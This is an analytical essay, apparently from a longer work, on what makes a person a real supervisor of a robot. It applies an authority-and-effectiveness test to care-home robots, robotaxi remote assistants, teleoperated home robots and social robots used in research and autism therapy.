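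The distinction between a supervisor and a decider matters because a robot can request help only with problems it detects. A car that confidently classifies a red light as green will not contact anybody. A supervisor watching the road may catch the error, but a decider, who only responds to requests, will not learn of it. Scholtz's driving coach also notices problems without being asked. The 2002 paper explicitly excluded cases in which the system detects that it needs a person and calls for one. Such calls have since become routine for robotaxis.

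Some familiar arrangements have less supervision by Koopman's standard than they seem to. The hospital dispatcher is a supervisor only while watching the floor plan, and is a decider or a responder while doing paperwork until the robot sends a message. The reminder robot's care worker is a decider during the evening hour, when silence counts as approval, and a responder when the robot's message arrives the next morning. The robot has no supervisor in Koopman's sense at half past eight, because nobody has the job of noticing, without being prompted, that this morning's reminder is going wrong.

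Koopman's criterion and Scholtz's can pick out different people. Koopman's remote supervisor may have only a red button that shuts the vehicle down, and no say in where it goes. A fleet manager who decides which streets the cars should serve has authority over their goals, but may never watch one drive. Scholtz's supervisor is supposed to do both jobs. When a company splits them, Koopman's criterion picks out the person who watches for danger, while Scholtz's picks out the person who sets the machine's goals. Koopman's choice is reasonable for vehicles, where the urgent risk is a crash and most people agree on what counts as one. But a companion robot may pursue the wrong goal without malfunctioning, and a person who can only shut it down can't correct that.

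### From a role to a test

A person can have the title of supervisor and still be unable to supervise effectively. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively, each necessary and all four together sufficient. The paper takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, so it derives the conditions from what a person needs to avert a risk reliably.

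The first condition is causal power, which means the person must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks it, as does someone whose stop button is broken. Sterz and colleagues call options that only seem to change something "pseudo-options", and they include cases where others ignore what the person does.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. This knowledge can be imperfect, but it includes what the system is doing and what effect an intervention would have.

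Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is drunk, severely sleep-deprived or having a seizure may lack it. A healthy person may also lack it in a badly designed job, for example if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.

The fourth condition is fitting intentions, which means the person must want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to the interests of the people affected. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrules it when it ranks people of colour highly. Even with enough power, knowledge and self-control, this person's oversight is ineffective at reducing the risks that matter.

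These conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues also acknowledge that their account works better for judging whether oversight is effective than for deciding whether something counts as oversight. Scholtz's assumption helps with the second question. If authority over goals identifies the supervisor, and the four conditions show whether that person can fill the role, they combine into a test with five questions, each about one person, one task and one period of time.

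1. Authority: may this person change the robot's goals in this task, or at least stop it?
2. Causal power: is there a way of doing so that works soon enough to matter?
3. Knowledge: would the person find out about trouble in time, even if the robot did not report it, and know what to do?
4. Self-control: can the person stay attentive and act on a decision?
5. Fitting intentions: does the person want the robot's work to go well for the people it affects?

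A person who fails the first question isn't the supervisor, even if they pass all the others. Someone who passes the first but fails a later one is a supervisor in name only. This seems right for a night guard who falls asleep, since they still have the job but aren't doing it.

Authority needs its own question because a person can have causal power without authority, or authority without causal power. A resident who feels sick and refuses the tablets has averted a risk. For Sterz and colleagues, this can count as causal power, which can be over a system's effects as well as over the system itself. But the robot will still come back ten minutes later, and again the next morning, because the resident has no say in its goals. Conversely, a manager who is entitled to change the timetable but has lost the password has authority without the causal power to use it.

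The words "or at least stop it" loosen the test, and Koopman's remote supervisor would fail without them. Stopping a robot removes a goal without replacing it, so someone who can only stop a robot has the least authority the test accepts. The third question includes Koopman's dividing line, but a supervisor can still use alarms, provided the machine's own reports are not the only source of information.

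The person served can pass this test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor measures the patient's glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump, often while the patient sleeps. The patient can override the algorithm's suggestions, change the target or switch the automation off, and is the main person who oversees it in real time. The patient also has information that doesn't come from the device, since shaking or sweating may be a sign of low glucose that the sensor has missed.

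This patient is more than a bystander or peer in Scholtz's sense, because adjusting the target changes the machine's goal. The arrangement has a serious weakness on the fourth question, though, because severely low glucose can make the patient lose consciousness just when someone has to intervene. If the patient is a child, a parent or school nurse may oversee the machine.

### A button without a view, and a view without a button

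Suppose the receptionist at a care home has a working button that halts every robot in the building. The manager has told the receptionist to use it in an emergency, so the receptionist has the authority to stop them. But the front desk has no camera, floor plan or log.

The receptionist lacks the knowledge a supervisor needs. If a robot on the second floor keeps waking a resident, nobody at the desk will know. Pressing the button now and then to be safe wouldn't help, because a robot that stops halfway through helping someone to stand may cause a fall. If a nurse notices that a robot has gone wrong and phones the desk, the receptionist can act on the call, and becomes a responder in Koopman's sense.

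Suppose a resident's daughter lives in another city and can watch the robot in her mother's room through a camera. She knows her mother well, sees that the reminders upset her, and cares a great deal, but she has no control over the robot. Goodrich and Schultz would call her an information consumer. Sterz and colleagues would call her an observer, who can see a risk but cannot stop it from causing harm.

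She becomes a supervisor only when the home gives her the right to decide something about the robot, such as when it may visit. Being able to telephone the home isn't enough. If the care worker on duty always answers and does as she asks, she can change what the robot does even though someone else presses the button, and Scholtz's supervisor also works through other people. But she still depends on the staff's willingness, which can end with a change of shift. If her calls go to voicemail, or the staff are polite and then carry on as before, the telephone only appears to give her control.

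The two cases need different remedies. The home could give the receptionist most of the missing information by providing a screen, some training and time to watch. But equipment can't give the daughter the authority she lacks. Even if the home installs an app with a stop button for relatives, it must still decide what happens when the daughter stops a robot that the nurse wants to keep running.

### When the conditions are spread over a team

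In the last case, a different member of a team meets each condition on the list. The manager is allowed to change the robot's goals, but only a technician at the manufacturer has a working means of changing them. The resident can see what is going wrong. A care worker on the night shift is awake, and a volunteer wants the residents to be well.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions work together when the same person sees the risk, wants to avert it and can do so. In this team, each member meets only one condition, so the team can't be relied on to avert the risk. The resident who sees the trouble may not report it, the technician who could fix it isn't motivated to, and the volunteer who wants to help doesn't know that anything is wrong.

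Real teams are usually better than this. Suppose that everyone is alert and well-meaning, and that only authority, power and knowledge are split between the manager, the technician and a care worker who sees the robot every day. There is a good case for calling the three of them together the supervisor. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) allows for oversight by one person or a team, and Gaube and colleagues define oversight as the work of "one or more people". They think spreading it over several people and organisations may often be essential.

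One of their examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist can overrule the tool for one patient but doesn't see how its errors add up over months. Clinical safety officers track those errors, and a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, but the committee never sees an individual scan in time to correct it. Nobody in this hospital could do all the overseeing alone. In air traffic control, controllers decide whether to accept the AI's advice for their own sector, while their supervisors decide whether to switch the system off. If a supervisor had to be a single person, these systems would count as unsupervised, even where the people involved catch most of the errors.

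The first objection is that when several people share the job, each may assume that another is watching. Gaube and colleagues also applied their framework to an AI system for hiring, and writing down who did what revealed a risk of diffusion of responsibility between two people with formal oversight duties. If two appointed overseers face this risk, it is greater for a manager, a technician and a care worker whom nobody has appointed. Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight never arises by accident, and that organisations have to assign people to it and train them. By that standard, the manager, technician and care worker are not yet overseeing the robot, even though each does part of the job.

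The definitions in Sterz and colleagues' account also fit individuals better than groups. Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, knowledge and self-control. Two people can share it only if each has all three, and nobody in the split team does. The researchers left out group responsibility for simplicity and say that the definition could be adapted to include it. Until someone adapts it, the account can't show that the manager, the technician and the care worker are jointly responsible for an outcome when none of them is individually responsible for it.

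Yanco and Drury's classification suggests that such people would be a team if they agreed on each command before giving it to the robot, rather than giving commands independently. A pilot and a sensor operator who jointly direct a drone agree on commands in this way. Party guests act independently if one asks a robot waiter for canapés and another wants drinks at a different table, and the robot then has to prioritize their orders. When people give conflicting orders without talking to each other, a rule in the software determines which one the robot follows first, and none of them may know the rule.

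The care worker, manager and technician at the care home can together count as a supervisor if they are reliably connected. The care worker must have a duty to report trouble and a phone number that somebody answers, the manager must be reachable, and the technician must be obliged to act on the manager's decision. Often, whoever runs this chain is the real supervisor, and the others observe and act on that person's behalf. Scholtz's supervisor, who hands interventions to others, is a person of this kind. But a chain can also run on standing rules, without anyone in charge of it from day to day, and in that case no individual is the supervisor.

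Acting through a chain of people also takes time, so whether they pass the test can differ between tasks. Suppose the robot reminds the resident about a tablet that the doctor cancelled yesterday. The care worker notices at half past eight, takes the tablet away and phones the manager. The manager agrees to the change by ten, and the technician removes the entry in the afternoon, well before the next reminder. The three of them together pass the test for the timetable. But if the same robot pushes against the resident's walking frame, the resident may fall before the care worker has finished dialling. The three lack causal power over the robot's movements, so the home needs someone in the room with a stop button within reach and permission to use it.

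## Remote workers who advise or take over

A robotaxi passenger depends on the car's software and also on remote assistants, who may work in an office a thousand miles away. These assistants answer the car's requests for help without steering it continuously, and the passenger may never learn whether one of them had a part in the trip. Most of the companies that employ them say that the assistants give advice and have no control over the car. If that is right, they probably aren't the car's supervisors, and it is hard to see who else could be while it is driving.

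In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent questions about remote assistants to seven companies that run self-driving vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compared the truck company's assistants to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. In its reply, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher monitors a whole flight, whereas a Waymo assistant deals with one question and moves on.

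### How a car gets help

Suppose a delivery van blocks a Waymo car's lane. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, a request for help goes roughly like this:

1. The car's software finds the situation ambiguous and sends a request. It may do so even if it could confidently proceed without help.
2. The system matches the request with a free assistant who has a certificate for that type of question.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and gives a piece of information, or suggests a path around the van. The software keeps driving in the meantime, and most of the time it resolves the question before an answer arrives.
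4. If an answer does arrive, the software decides whether to use it. In one Waymo video, the car delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to enter its path.
5. The assistant returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which will probably come from a different car.

The exchange takes seconds on average. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty.

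Motional, another robotaxi company, describes a slower version. Its car usually stops first, then sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. The software checks the surroundings again before the car moves, and keeps it stopped if something is in the way. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, Motional may send someone to the car.

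Both versions include instructing, one of the five functions in Sheridan and Hennessy's account of supervision, but almost no monitoring. Waymo insists that its assistants are not expected to watch cars for trouble. That makes them deciders in Koopman's classification, since the car has to detect the problem. Nuro also says that its assistants only provide "limited, structured input", but in the same letter it refers to assistants "who supervise vehicles".

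### Seventy assistants and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one assistant for about 43 cars. The assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so this ratio doesn't measure how many cars one person can supervise.

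The figures put a limit on how much human attention a ride can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Spread over 400,000 rides, that is less than two minutes per ride, even if no assistant is ever idle or dealing with a crash. Waymo's assistants therefore can't be watching every ride from start to finish. But an exchange lasts only seconds, so there could be several per ride, and the figures don't show how often they happen.

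Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote assistants intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called the number a trade secret and added that the raw count would reveal little about how well its cars drive, since the software resolves most requests itself. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. This suggests that its cars have learned to get around these obstacles, but it doesn't show whether the total number of remote interactions has fallen.

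I think the refusal is the inquiry's most important finding, because the missing number would show how much the cars depend on people. That number would be even more useful alongside the other figure Markey requested, the proportion of sessions in which the human's input changed the car's plan.

Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a driving licence recognised there rather than a US one. The specialists who handle collisions and talk to the police all work in the United States. Markey's office considers overseas staffing a risk, partly because people who have never passed a US driving test may not know US road rules. Waymo says it trains the assistants on local rules.

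The inquiry also asked about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo's median was about 150 milliseconds one way for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Nuro reported 200. May Mobility's was usually between 100 and 140 but could reach 500. Zoox's worst case was 333. At Motional, a signal took 300 milliseconds from the car to the assistant and 80 back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office points to research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance.

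Latency is probably a smaller problem for assistants than the inquiry implies. A delay of a tenth of a second matters a great deal to someone steering a moving car, as the early experiments with remote manipulators showed it did for grippers, but much less to someone answering a question about a stopped car, who needs far longer than that to read the question and look at the picture. A more serious problem, which a faster connection won't fix, is an assistant who misreads the picture.

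### The school bus in Austin

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

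An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before the assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

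Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether the picture was out of date. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and only Waymo's overseas staff can do the job with a foreign licence. The car had already stopped for the bus when it sent its question, and the bus's arms were still out when the car left. A picture a fraction of a second old should therefore have shown much the same scene.

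The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its preliminary account in March. It was also looking at other cases in which Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin, including one two days after this incident, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further one on 25 March. Waymo had announced a software recall for 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, a month before the incident on East Oltorf Street. In that incident, the car stopped, as it should, and moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. The other cases may not all have resulted from an assistant's mistake, since software can also misjudge a bus on its own.

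### Is advice a safety role?

The companies' position amounts to a short argument:

1. A remote assistant only gives advice. The software does the steering, braking and accelerating.
2. The software can reject the advice, and will do so if following it would be unsafe.
3. Therefore, a remote assistant has no safety-critical role.

Interiano bases the conclusion on a 2023 best-practice document from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. According to the document, remote assistance can't perform safety-critical functions "like the dynamic driving task", the industry's term for the real-time work of driving.

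The first premise is literally true of most of the companies. Aurora, May Mobility and Motional say that their assistants cannot steer or brake the vehicles. Waymo had the auditing firm TÜV SÜD check whether its assistants' work counts as assistance rather than remote driving, and the firm confirmed that Waymo follows the consortium's guidance.

Koopman objects that steering and braking are only part of driving. A human driver also has to work out what an object is or whether a traffic light is red, and these judgments are part of the dynamic driving task. When a car sends such a question to an assistant, the assistant does a small part of the driving. On East Oltorf Street, the hard part was deciding whether the bus had its signals on, and the only choice left after that was whether to drive forward or stay put.

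May Mobility's letter gives another reason to doubt that "advice" is the right word. The company's assistants can approve choices that may take the car outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". If the car needs their approval before making such a choice, they are giving permission, even though the software still checks whether the manoeuvre is safe.

The second premise is more plausible for some kinds of advice than for others. If an assistant suggests a path around a van and a cyclist is on that path, the car can detect the cyclist with its own sensors and reject the path. The examples from Waymo and Motional are of this kind. But when the car asks whether the bus has active signals, it does so because its software couldn't determine the answer clearly, so it can't reliably check the reply against that same uncertain judgment. A check for obstacles would also have found nothing wrong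 with driving on, because the bus was not in the car's way.

Waymo could still design its software to rely less on some answers. When the car's sensors detect a possible school bus and the assistant disagrees, the car might stay stopped or send the question to a second assistant. That would make its ability to reject advice more useful in cases like this one, where the car could have rejected the answer but drove past the bus.

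Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Koopman argues that a remote worker whose answer changes what the car does bears some responsibility for the result, and that the company would have no reason to pay people to answer questions if their answers never had any effect.

The companies have a reasonable reply to this. Waymo says its cars ask for context even when they could proceed on their own, as a "helpful safety redundancy". A second opinion can be useful even if the first is usually right. Aurora says its trucks must remain safe if an assistant never responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo also reports that, over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas.

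These points don't fully answer the objection, because a car that responds safely when no assistant answers can still endanger people by acting on a wrong answer. The NTSB's account doesn't establish whether the car in Austin would have waited until the bus left if no assistant had answered, or whether its software would have made the same mistake a few seconds later. Waymo's good safety record results from the cars and the assistants together, so it can't show that the assistants make no difference to safety.

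Companies' rules for their assistants also suggest that they expect the assistants' answers to matter. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness, gives 45% of its assistants a random drug and alcohol test every three months, and immediately withdraws their certification for mistakes. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. These precautions are sensible because a tired assistant could misread a traffic light.

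Some of the work is about safety in a more ordinary sense. NTSB investigators describe a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo car braked but hit a student on foot, who reported minor injuries. An assistant in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The assistant had no part in the braking, but whether someone makes that call matters a good deal to an injured person.

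### When the remote worker drives

Tesla's arrangement doesn't fit the argument, because its remote workers can drive. In its reply to Markey, Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car that is stuck in a bad place. The worker may take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Before taking control, the worker can try smaller steps, such as giving advice, changing the destination or nudging the car a short distance forwards or backwards.

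Waymo has a more limited tool. If a car has stopped in a lane on a fast road, a specialist can prompt it to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla's remote drivers have had accidents, including two in Austin that became public when Tesla released its full crash reports (Electrek, 2026). In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for support. A remote worker took over, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another worker took over after a similar request and hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla's report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, confirms that the car was stationary when the second worker took control. Neither car was carrying passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights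 the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla first listed a driver as remote in a federal report after a third crash, in Houston.

Three crashes are too few to compare the safety of remote driving with that of other kinds of driving, especially since Tesla hasn't disclosed how often its workers take over. Both Austin crashes happened within the 10 mph limit, so the limit reduces the damage from mistakes but doesn't prevent them.

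During a takeover, the remote worker is the car's operator. The safety monitor is better placed to supervise, being in the car, able to see the fence and possibly able to notice trouble that nobody has reported. To supervise a remote driver in practice, the monitor needs a brake or stop button that overrides the driver's commands, and needs to know that watching the driver is part of the job.

### Who supervises a car with no monitor

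A Waymo car has no such person on board. Its remote assistants don't know enough to count as supervisors, whatever authority they may have, because they learn only of the problems that a car reports. The passenger may see a danger but, like the daughter with only a camera view, can't supervise without a way to act on it.

This gap can matter on a fast road, because assistants who wait for questions can't keep a car out of a closure it doesn't recognise. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a motorway near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic.

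California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November, and the company paused motorway rides in all its other markets. People can therefore change what the cars are allowed to do, but in this case it took days and several incidents. Waymo's managers supervise the fleet largely by reviewing past incidents and changing the rules. No person supervises a particular car during a particular ride. That may be acceptable if the software is good enough, and the injury figures are strong evidence that it often is. A company that defends the arrangement should rely on that evidence, not on the presence of 70 remote workers who are handling requests from other cars.

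### A company employee in the living room

*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a humanoid robot from the company 1X that is supposed to do housework such as folding laundry and tidying shelves. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", a company employee who guides it through the work remotely. The robot is meant to learn from these sessions, so the employee is both doing the chore and producing training material.

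Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes* explains that the employee wears a virtual-reality headset and that rings on the robot's ears light up during remote control. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the employee can see through NEO's cameras and hear through its microphones. A Motional assistant has access only to the sensors on the outside of the car and cannot see or hear inside the cabin. That restriction would make no sense for NEO, which works inside the home.

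According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, 1X has promised that owners can use an app to set when an employee may take control and to mark rooms, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, that the robot may not enter under remote control. The company also says it will blur the faces of people who don't want to appear on video. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* also reports that a remote operator needs the owner's approval.

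It is less clear how much an owner can refuse. Particle.news reports that early buyers must accept remote control and data collection in their homes. But TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X as saying that customers can opt out of helping to improve NEO, and that the company does not sell their data or use it to profile them. The two reports may be compatible if owners can keep their data out of training but must still let an employee see the room during a session. Bernt Børnich, the company's chief executive, says 1X cannot improve the product without the data.

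These protections were promises about a product that few people, if any, had at home. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported in the spring that the company's factory in Hayward, California, was in full production and that the first private customers would get their robots by the end of the year. A 1X press release on ohsem.me said that robots from the production line were going to the company's laboratory and to internal home testing. By early December 2026 there was no clear public report of a delivery to a private customer, although some headlines implied that the robot had already arrived.

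It is also uncertain how much NEO can do without an employee. At the launch, 1X promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night from the first day. 1X later announced an AI model that it says lets NEO generate and carry out actions in countless situations. Outside reports were more cautious. Early demonstrations often relied on remote control, and in July Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, described a robot that was on sale but worked under an operator in a headset. It seems safest to assume that the first owners will need the employees for much of the housework.

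### Owner, employee or company

Suppose an owner books an hour on Tuesday afternoon for NEO to empty the dishwasher, marks the bedroom as off limits and goes to work. The owner has set the goal and the boundaries and can cancel the booking, which is more authority than a robotaxi passenger has. But once the owner leaves, nobody in the house will notice if the robot puts a hot pan on a plastic chopping board. The owner planned the task and instructed the robot, then stopped monitoring it, as 1X's advertising encourages customers to do.

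An owner who stays in the kitchen supervises the session even though a professional is moving the robot's arms, just as someone can supervise a decorator without holding the brush. The owner can see the pan, speak up, and end the session if the app or robot has a quick way to do so. The lit rings on the robot's ears help by showing that there is a person to talk to.

The employee sees the most and can act the fastest, but is a teleoperator while moving the robot's arms directly. If the employee lets NEO stack the plates by itself and watches in case one slips, the employee becomes its supervisor for a minute or two. When the owner is away, the employee has to both do the work and notice when it is going wrong. Human drivers do both all the time, but they are in the car and share the consequences.

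Privacy protections can also make this job harder. Blurring faces keeps a stranger from seeing what visitors look like, but also hides frightened expressions. If a frail parent is in the house, the owner may want the employee to be able to see when the parent looks frightened. No setting gives both full privacy and full awareness, so the owner has to decide how to balance them, preferably after asking the parent.

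The company has a different kind of control. It hires and trains the employees, writes the software that keeps the robot out of the bedroom, and decides what happens to the recordings. It could also have a team leader watch some sessions live, who would supervise the employee, and also the robot if able to stop it. Without someone in that role, the company sets the conditions for a session but doesn't supervise it. 1X also benefits more from a session that teaches NEO something new than from another hour of a chore it already knows. This interest needn't conflict with the owner's, but an employee who has to choose between finishing quickly and recording a better demonstration should know whose interest comes first.

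The robot's owner may also not be the person it serves. A daughter could buy a NEO for her father, install the app on her own phone and approve a session from another city. A stranger would then remotely operate the robot in his kitchen at a time she had picked. If it got in his way, he would have to phone her to cancel the booking, unless she or 1X had given him a way to stop the robot himself.

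## Programmers, therapists and evaluators of social robots

When a 1X employee controls NEO, the lit rings on the robot's ears show that a person is involved. Researchers who study social robots, by contrast, have often had a hidden person choose what the robot says, and let the child or adult in front of it believe that it acts by itself. Other people write a social robot's software, or judge the robot later by scoring videos of its sessions. The robot serves none of these people. Each of them does some of a supervisor's work, but that may not be enough to make them its supervisor.

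### The hidden operator

Researchers call this arrangement "Wizard of Oz", after the story in which a man behind a curtain pretends to be a great wizard. The hidden person, or wizard, may steer the robot, move its arms or pick its sentences. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (Thill, 2026) describes the method's original purpose in natural language processing, where a person did the parts that nobody could program yet. Developers collected data from the conversations, used them to write code for one part of the wizard's job, and checked that the system still worked as well as before. They repeated this until the wizard had nothing left to do.

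Thill argues that research on robots has largely lost this purpose. The paper gives no count, but an older review is consistent with the claim. In 2012, Laurel Riek reviewed 54 Wizard of Oz experiments with robots, published between 2001 and 2011, and found that only 24.1% reported using the method in repeated rounds. In most of the others, the wizard was probably a way of running the experiment rather than a step towards a robot that could work without one.

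Riek also found that researchers limited what the wizard could make the robot say or do in 90.7% of the experiments, but limited what the wizard could perceive in only 11%. Participants therefore usually met a robot that could say and do only a few things but understood the conversation as well as a person. Researchers reported training the wizard in only 5.4% of the experiments, and measuring the wizard's mistakes in only two of the 54.

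The wizard's job is harder than it looks. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) draws on interviews with 20 researchers, nine of whom mentioned delays caused by the wizard. Some wizards had too much information to take in, and some had no training. Seven interviewees mentioned difficulty keeping the wizard hidden. In the pilot tests for *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023), people suspected that researchers were controlling the robot, even when the team masked the real key presses and mouse clicks with random ones. No participant suspected this after the team built a silent remote control that a researcher could keep in a pocket while wandering about and looking at a phone.

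A wizard who chooses every sentence the robot says is an operator in Scholtz's sense, working towards a goal the experiment has already fixed. But Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova note in *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots* that the wizard is usually the experimenter or a confederate. An experimenter acting as the wizard can also change the robot's goals or end the session, and so is both operator and supervisor. If the wizard is a hired student with a script, the supervisor is more likely to be the experimenter, provided the experimenter is watching.

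A robot's operator has to divide attention between controlling the robot and watching over the person it talks to. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) had five novice operators, or "wizards", control a robot head through three interfaces. Each wizard held three five-minute conversations with each of five people, 75 in all. The most restricted interface gave the wizard a fixed camera view, a transcript of the person's speech, and buttons for ready-made replies. Another added live sound. The third was a virtual-reality headset that let wizards look around through a camera on the robot and speak in their own voices, while the robot's face copied their expressions.

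People preferred talking to the robot when the wizard wore the headset, and the wizards felt more connected to them. But the wizards also found the headset the most demanding of the three interfaces. The most restricted interface produced the longest silences. Since the headset gave wizards both a better view and more freedom of expression, the experiment can't show which of these made the work harder. It does suggest that a wizard who knows more about the person may also have less attention left to notice when something is wrong.

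Hiding the wizard also means that a child who tells the robot to stop doesn't know a person is listening who can stop it, and can't appeal to that person if the robot carries on. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* calls it vital to debrief participants properly, but debriefing can't help anyone during the session.

### A therapist with a veto

Therapists have used robots controlled by human operators, known as wizards, with autistic children, partly because some of these children respond more readily to technology than to people. This is expensive because each session needs an additional person to run the robot. In *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy* (2017), Esteban, Baxter and colleagues described an alternative they developed in DREAM, a European project. They aimed for "supervised autonomy", in which the therapist sets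 the robot's goals and can override each action before the robot carries it out. They considered full autonomy unrealistic, and also undesirable, because every action in therapy has to suit the child and the moment.

The child sat at a small table opposite NAO, a humanoid robot small enough to stand on it, and practised imitating movements, taking turns, or looking where somebody else was looking. The system was designed to work in a cycle:

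1. Three cameras and two depth sensors around the table record the child's gaze, movements, facial expressions and speech, and the objects the child picks up.
2. Software compares these data with types of behaviour that therapists have defined, and gives a probability for each. From the recent history of the session, it then estimates how engaged and motivated the child is, and how well the child is doing. It may also report that it can't tell.
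3. A controller proposes what the robot should do next. This is normally the next step in a script written by clinicians, but if the child has lost interest, the controller can propose winning back the child's attention first.
4. The proposal goes to the therapist, who has a short time to choose a different action. If the therapist does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal.
5. A learning algorithm uses the therapist's decision to improve later proposals.

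An alarm system runs alongside the cycle. If a technical limit or an ethical problem prevents the robot from acting, it switches to neutral behaviour and asks the therapist for help. The therapist can also overrule the robot at any time.

For the therapist, step 4 is at level 6 on the 1978 scale, as the medication reminder's timetable is for the care worker. The care worker has an hour to object but is elsewhere when the robot acts, whereas the therapist has only a moment but can see the child. Seeing the child matters because the software's judgment was limited. According to Esteban and colleagues, for instance, it recognised happiness better than other expressions. A therapist who sees that a child is frightened doesn't have to wait for the software to detect it.

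This therapist is probably the clearest example of a supervisor in social robotics. The therapist has authority over the goals, can overrule the robot in practice, has knowledge that doesn't come from the robot, and is there for the child's benefit. The weak point is the therapist's attention. One aim of DREAM was to free therapists to oversee different children, and a therapist who is looking at another child when a proposal appears will approve it without seeing it.

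Esteban and colleagues had not settled whether the child should know when the therapist overrules the robot. The therapist could do it openly, so that the child understands that robots make mistakes too, or use agreed code words, so that the child does not notice. Hiding the veto would keep the session smooth but bring back some of the concealment of the Wizard of Oz method.

The paper's early clinical results were mixed, and they don't show how well the therapist's veto works because a human operator, or "wizard", imitated the planned system in those sessions. In a survey for the project, respondents wanted the therapist to stay. 48% agreed and 37% strongly agreed that using social robots in therapy for autistic children was ethically acceptable, but these figures fell to 18% and 8% for robots that replace therapists in teaching these children skills. However, only 22% of the respondents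 were parents of autistic children, and 16% were therapists or teachers.

### A tutor that learned from corrections

The method in steps 4 and 5 is called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). Its designers hoped that the robot's proposals would improve with each correction, until the supervisor had little left to correct. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) reported the first test of SPARC with people.

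The study involved 75 children, mostly aged eight to ten, at two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Each child played four rounds of a touchscreen game about which animals eat what, with a NAO robot as tutor, and took a test before, between and after the rounds. For 25 children, the robot gave instructions but no help during the game. For another 25, a psychology PhD student supervised the robot with a tablet. This student, whom the paper calls the teacher, knew little about machine learning and didn't know the study's hypotheses. For the last 25, the robot used what it had learned from the teacher, and nobody corrected it.

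The robot started the supervised sessions with no knowledge of tutoring. The teacher selected its actions from 655 possibilities, such as moving an animal closer to its food or encouraging the child. The robot soon began to suggest actions, and it carried out each one after a short delay unless the teacher cancelled it.

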